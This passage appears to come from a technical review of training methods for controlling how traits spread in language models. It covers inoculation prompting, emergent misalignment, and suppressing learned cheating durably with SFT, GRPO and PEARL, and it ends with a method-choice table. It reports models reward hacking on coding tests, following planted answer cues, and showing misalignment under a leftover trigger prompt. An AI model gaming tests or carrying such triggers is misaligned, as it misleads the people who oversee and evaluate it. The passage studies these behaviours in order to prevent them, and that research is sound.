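Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts and leaves it out of later ones. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model almost never used Spanish on ordinary prompts, but it still often wrote in capitals. Inoculating against capitals had the reverse effect.

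Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This fits how SFT works, because if the instruction already makes Spanish likely, training on the examples can do little to make it more likely.

The instruction has to name the right trait. During training on insecure code, telling the model it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced emergent misalignment, although the model still wrote insecure code. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors had no such effect.

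In the recipe case, an instruction to avoid eggplant would probably suppress the aversion that the developer wants. The instruction should instead describe the unwanted spread, for example by telling the model that it dislikes all vegetables.

A developer can compare candidate instructions before training by measuring how strongly each one brings out the trait in the untrained model. A separate paper by Wichers and other researchers, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions which bring out the trait more strongly tend to work better. Anthropic cautions that this correlation is noisy, and that more passes through the data sometimes weakened the effect. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models.

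Inoculation prompting becomes unreliable when no instruction can bring out the unwanted trait. Riché and colleagues propose training a small set of add-on weights to show the trait, attaching these weights during the main training and then discarding them. In three setups where instructions failed to elicit the trait, this approach suppressed it well, while inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods. Across all nine setups, the size of the new approach's advantage is uncertain.

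Inoculation can also leave triggers behind. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The model later gave misaligned answers when merely told in a system prompt that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI". Tests therefore need to include the original instruction, its opposite, harmless instructions of similar form, and no instruction at all.

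#### Where the results disagree

Simple instructions have failed under SFT on realistic data. Jose and Stastny cite earlier work by Jose in which complex traits needed specific instructions. The training examples in that work were plausible-looking attempts to cheat on coding tests and other tasks. A short instruction to cheat made little difference to the wider misalignment, and the instruction that eventually worked reused much of the prompt that had generated the examples.

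Yet simple instructions have worked in several RL experiments. Riché and colleagues report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's RL on its own coding tasks. Jose and Stastny used similar instructions with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. The inoculated models learned to cheat but were about as misaligned as models that had never learned to. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking in RL, two smaller Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time during training but almost never after the instruction was removed.

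One explanation is that an RL model writes its answers with the instruction in view, so the instruction accounts for most of their content. Answers from another source contain much that a short instruction doesn't explain. Dubiński and colleagues found some support for this with SFT on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 was trained on answers it had written under the inoculation instruction, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under that instruction, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Training on its own answers also eliminated misalignment under a harmless instruction and under the opposite of the inoculation instruction. However, Qwen3-32B did not show this benefit in a similar experiment.

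Inoculation has not always worked in RL either. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit, and the instruction to cheat gave the highest average rate of misalignment. They acknowledge that low rates and wide error bars make this result hard to interpret. In RL, the instruction also changes which answers the model tries, so it can speed up learning of the behaviour the developer hopes to contain.

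To avoid using an instruction during RL, Jose and Stastny also tried training the Llama model beforehand on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating on tests as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then described cheating favourably, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 across five. How favourably a model describes a behaviour is therefore a poor predictor of how that behaviour will spread in later training.

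### Making a suppression last

After a developer removes an unwanted behaviour, further training may bring it back. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* compares methods on this problem. The researchers trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a cue, such as a claim that a senior researcher had named option E. They then tried to remove the behaviour using 1,000 other questions with cues.

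SFT trained the model on correct worked answers to these questions. GRPO rewarded the correct option and penalised the one planted in the cue. The third method, PEARL, adds rollouts to GRPO that start partway through a cheating answer, so that the model practises recovering from one. All three used the same number of prompts and updates. The cheating rates below are the share of questions that the model got right without a cue but answered with the planted option when given one.

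| GPT-OSS 20B | SFT | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, just after suppression | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Cheating, after 2,000 examples of the old behaviour | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |
| Cheating, after 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Accuracy without a cue, just after suppression | 57.2% | 56.1% | 58.7% |

The cheating rate was 26.1% in the original model, which nobody had trained to cheat, and 70.3% before suppression. Retraining on the old behaviour pushed the SFT and GRPO models above 26.1%, but not the PEARL model. Suppression was about equally durable with ordinary SFT and GRPO here.

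GRPO alone failed on the smaller Qwen3-4B. Cheating stayed at 74.8% and accuracy without a cue fell to 25.1%, probably because too few rollouts resisted the cue to give a useful comparison. Adding a short round of SFT before GRPO brought cheating down to 1.3%, but accuracy was only 40.8%, compared with 47.4% for SFT alone. SFT also held up better than PEARL after 2,000 examples of the old behaviour. So SFT is a reasonable first choice for a small model when the cue is known and correct answers are available.

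The methods differed more when the bad behaviour had no single cue. Training on insecure code made GPT-OSS broadly misaligned, and the researchers suppressed the misalignment with general safety data. They then retrained the models on 18,000 examples of insecure code. Misalignment returned to 14.8% after SFT, 6.3% after GRPO and 1.7% after PEARL. GRPO and PEARL both started from a short round of SFT. They were also trained on scores from the same judge model that measured the result, but three other judges ranked the methods in the same order.

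Wanted behaviours can also fade. De la Fuente and Conmy took a Qwen model that had learned from Claude's answers to act less in its own interest, then continued SFT on generic examples that the model had answered itself. At the worst point, the model had lost 88% of the improvement, compared with 39% for a version that had also trained beforehand on documents about the intended values. Each figure comes from one run.

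RL on beneficial traits may also make behaviour more durable. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, the general alignment score fell by 0.08 for the model trained on these traits and by 0.36 for the comparison model. But the comparison model had not been through any RL, so the protection may come from RL in general rather than from the traits.

None of these studies measured whether a behaviour fades at the same rate on its triggers and on closely related inputs. After later training, a model might still show an aversion to eggplant but no longer to aubergine, so a developer should repeat the whole test of spread after each later stage of training.

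### Choosing a method

| Spread wanted | Data available | Method to try first | Result that would show it failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider, to whatever a reason covers | Example answers and a reason | SFT on answers that state the reason, with ordinary prompts answered by the model mixed in | A neutral sentence widens the spread as much, or general ability falls |
| Wider, across many domains | Varied prompts and criteria for scoring, but no ideal answers | RL with a small share of these prompts in the usual mixture | The same prompts with a general helpfulness reward do as well, or refusals rise in everyday chat |
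| Narrower, sparing known neighbours | Prompts that mention the neighbours | SFT answers that use the neighbours, or an RL penalty for avoiding them | The model avoids neighbours left out of training, or the behaviour appears when the trigger comes up in other tasks |
| Narrower, when the data also teaches a wider trait | A short instruction that brings out the wider trait | Inoculation prompting | The trait returns under the instruction, its opposite or a similar one, or the wanted behaviour weakens |
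| Narrower, when no instruction brings out the wider trait | Separate examples of the trait | Add-on weights that show the trait during training | The trait remains, or the wanted behaviour weakens |
| None, for a behaviour tied to a known cue | Correct answers to prompts with the cue | SFT | The behaviour returns after training on a few hundred old examples or on unrelated data |
| None, for a broad behaviour with no clear cue | Saved bad answers and a reliable judge | GRPO with some rollouts that start partway through bad answers | A different judge still finds the behaviour, or it returns after further training |
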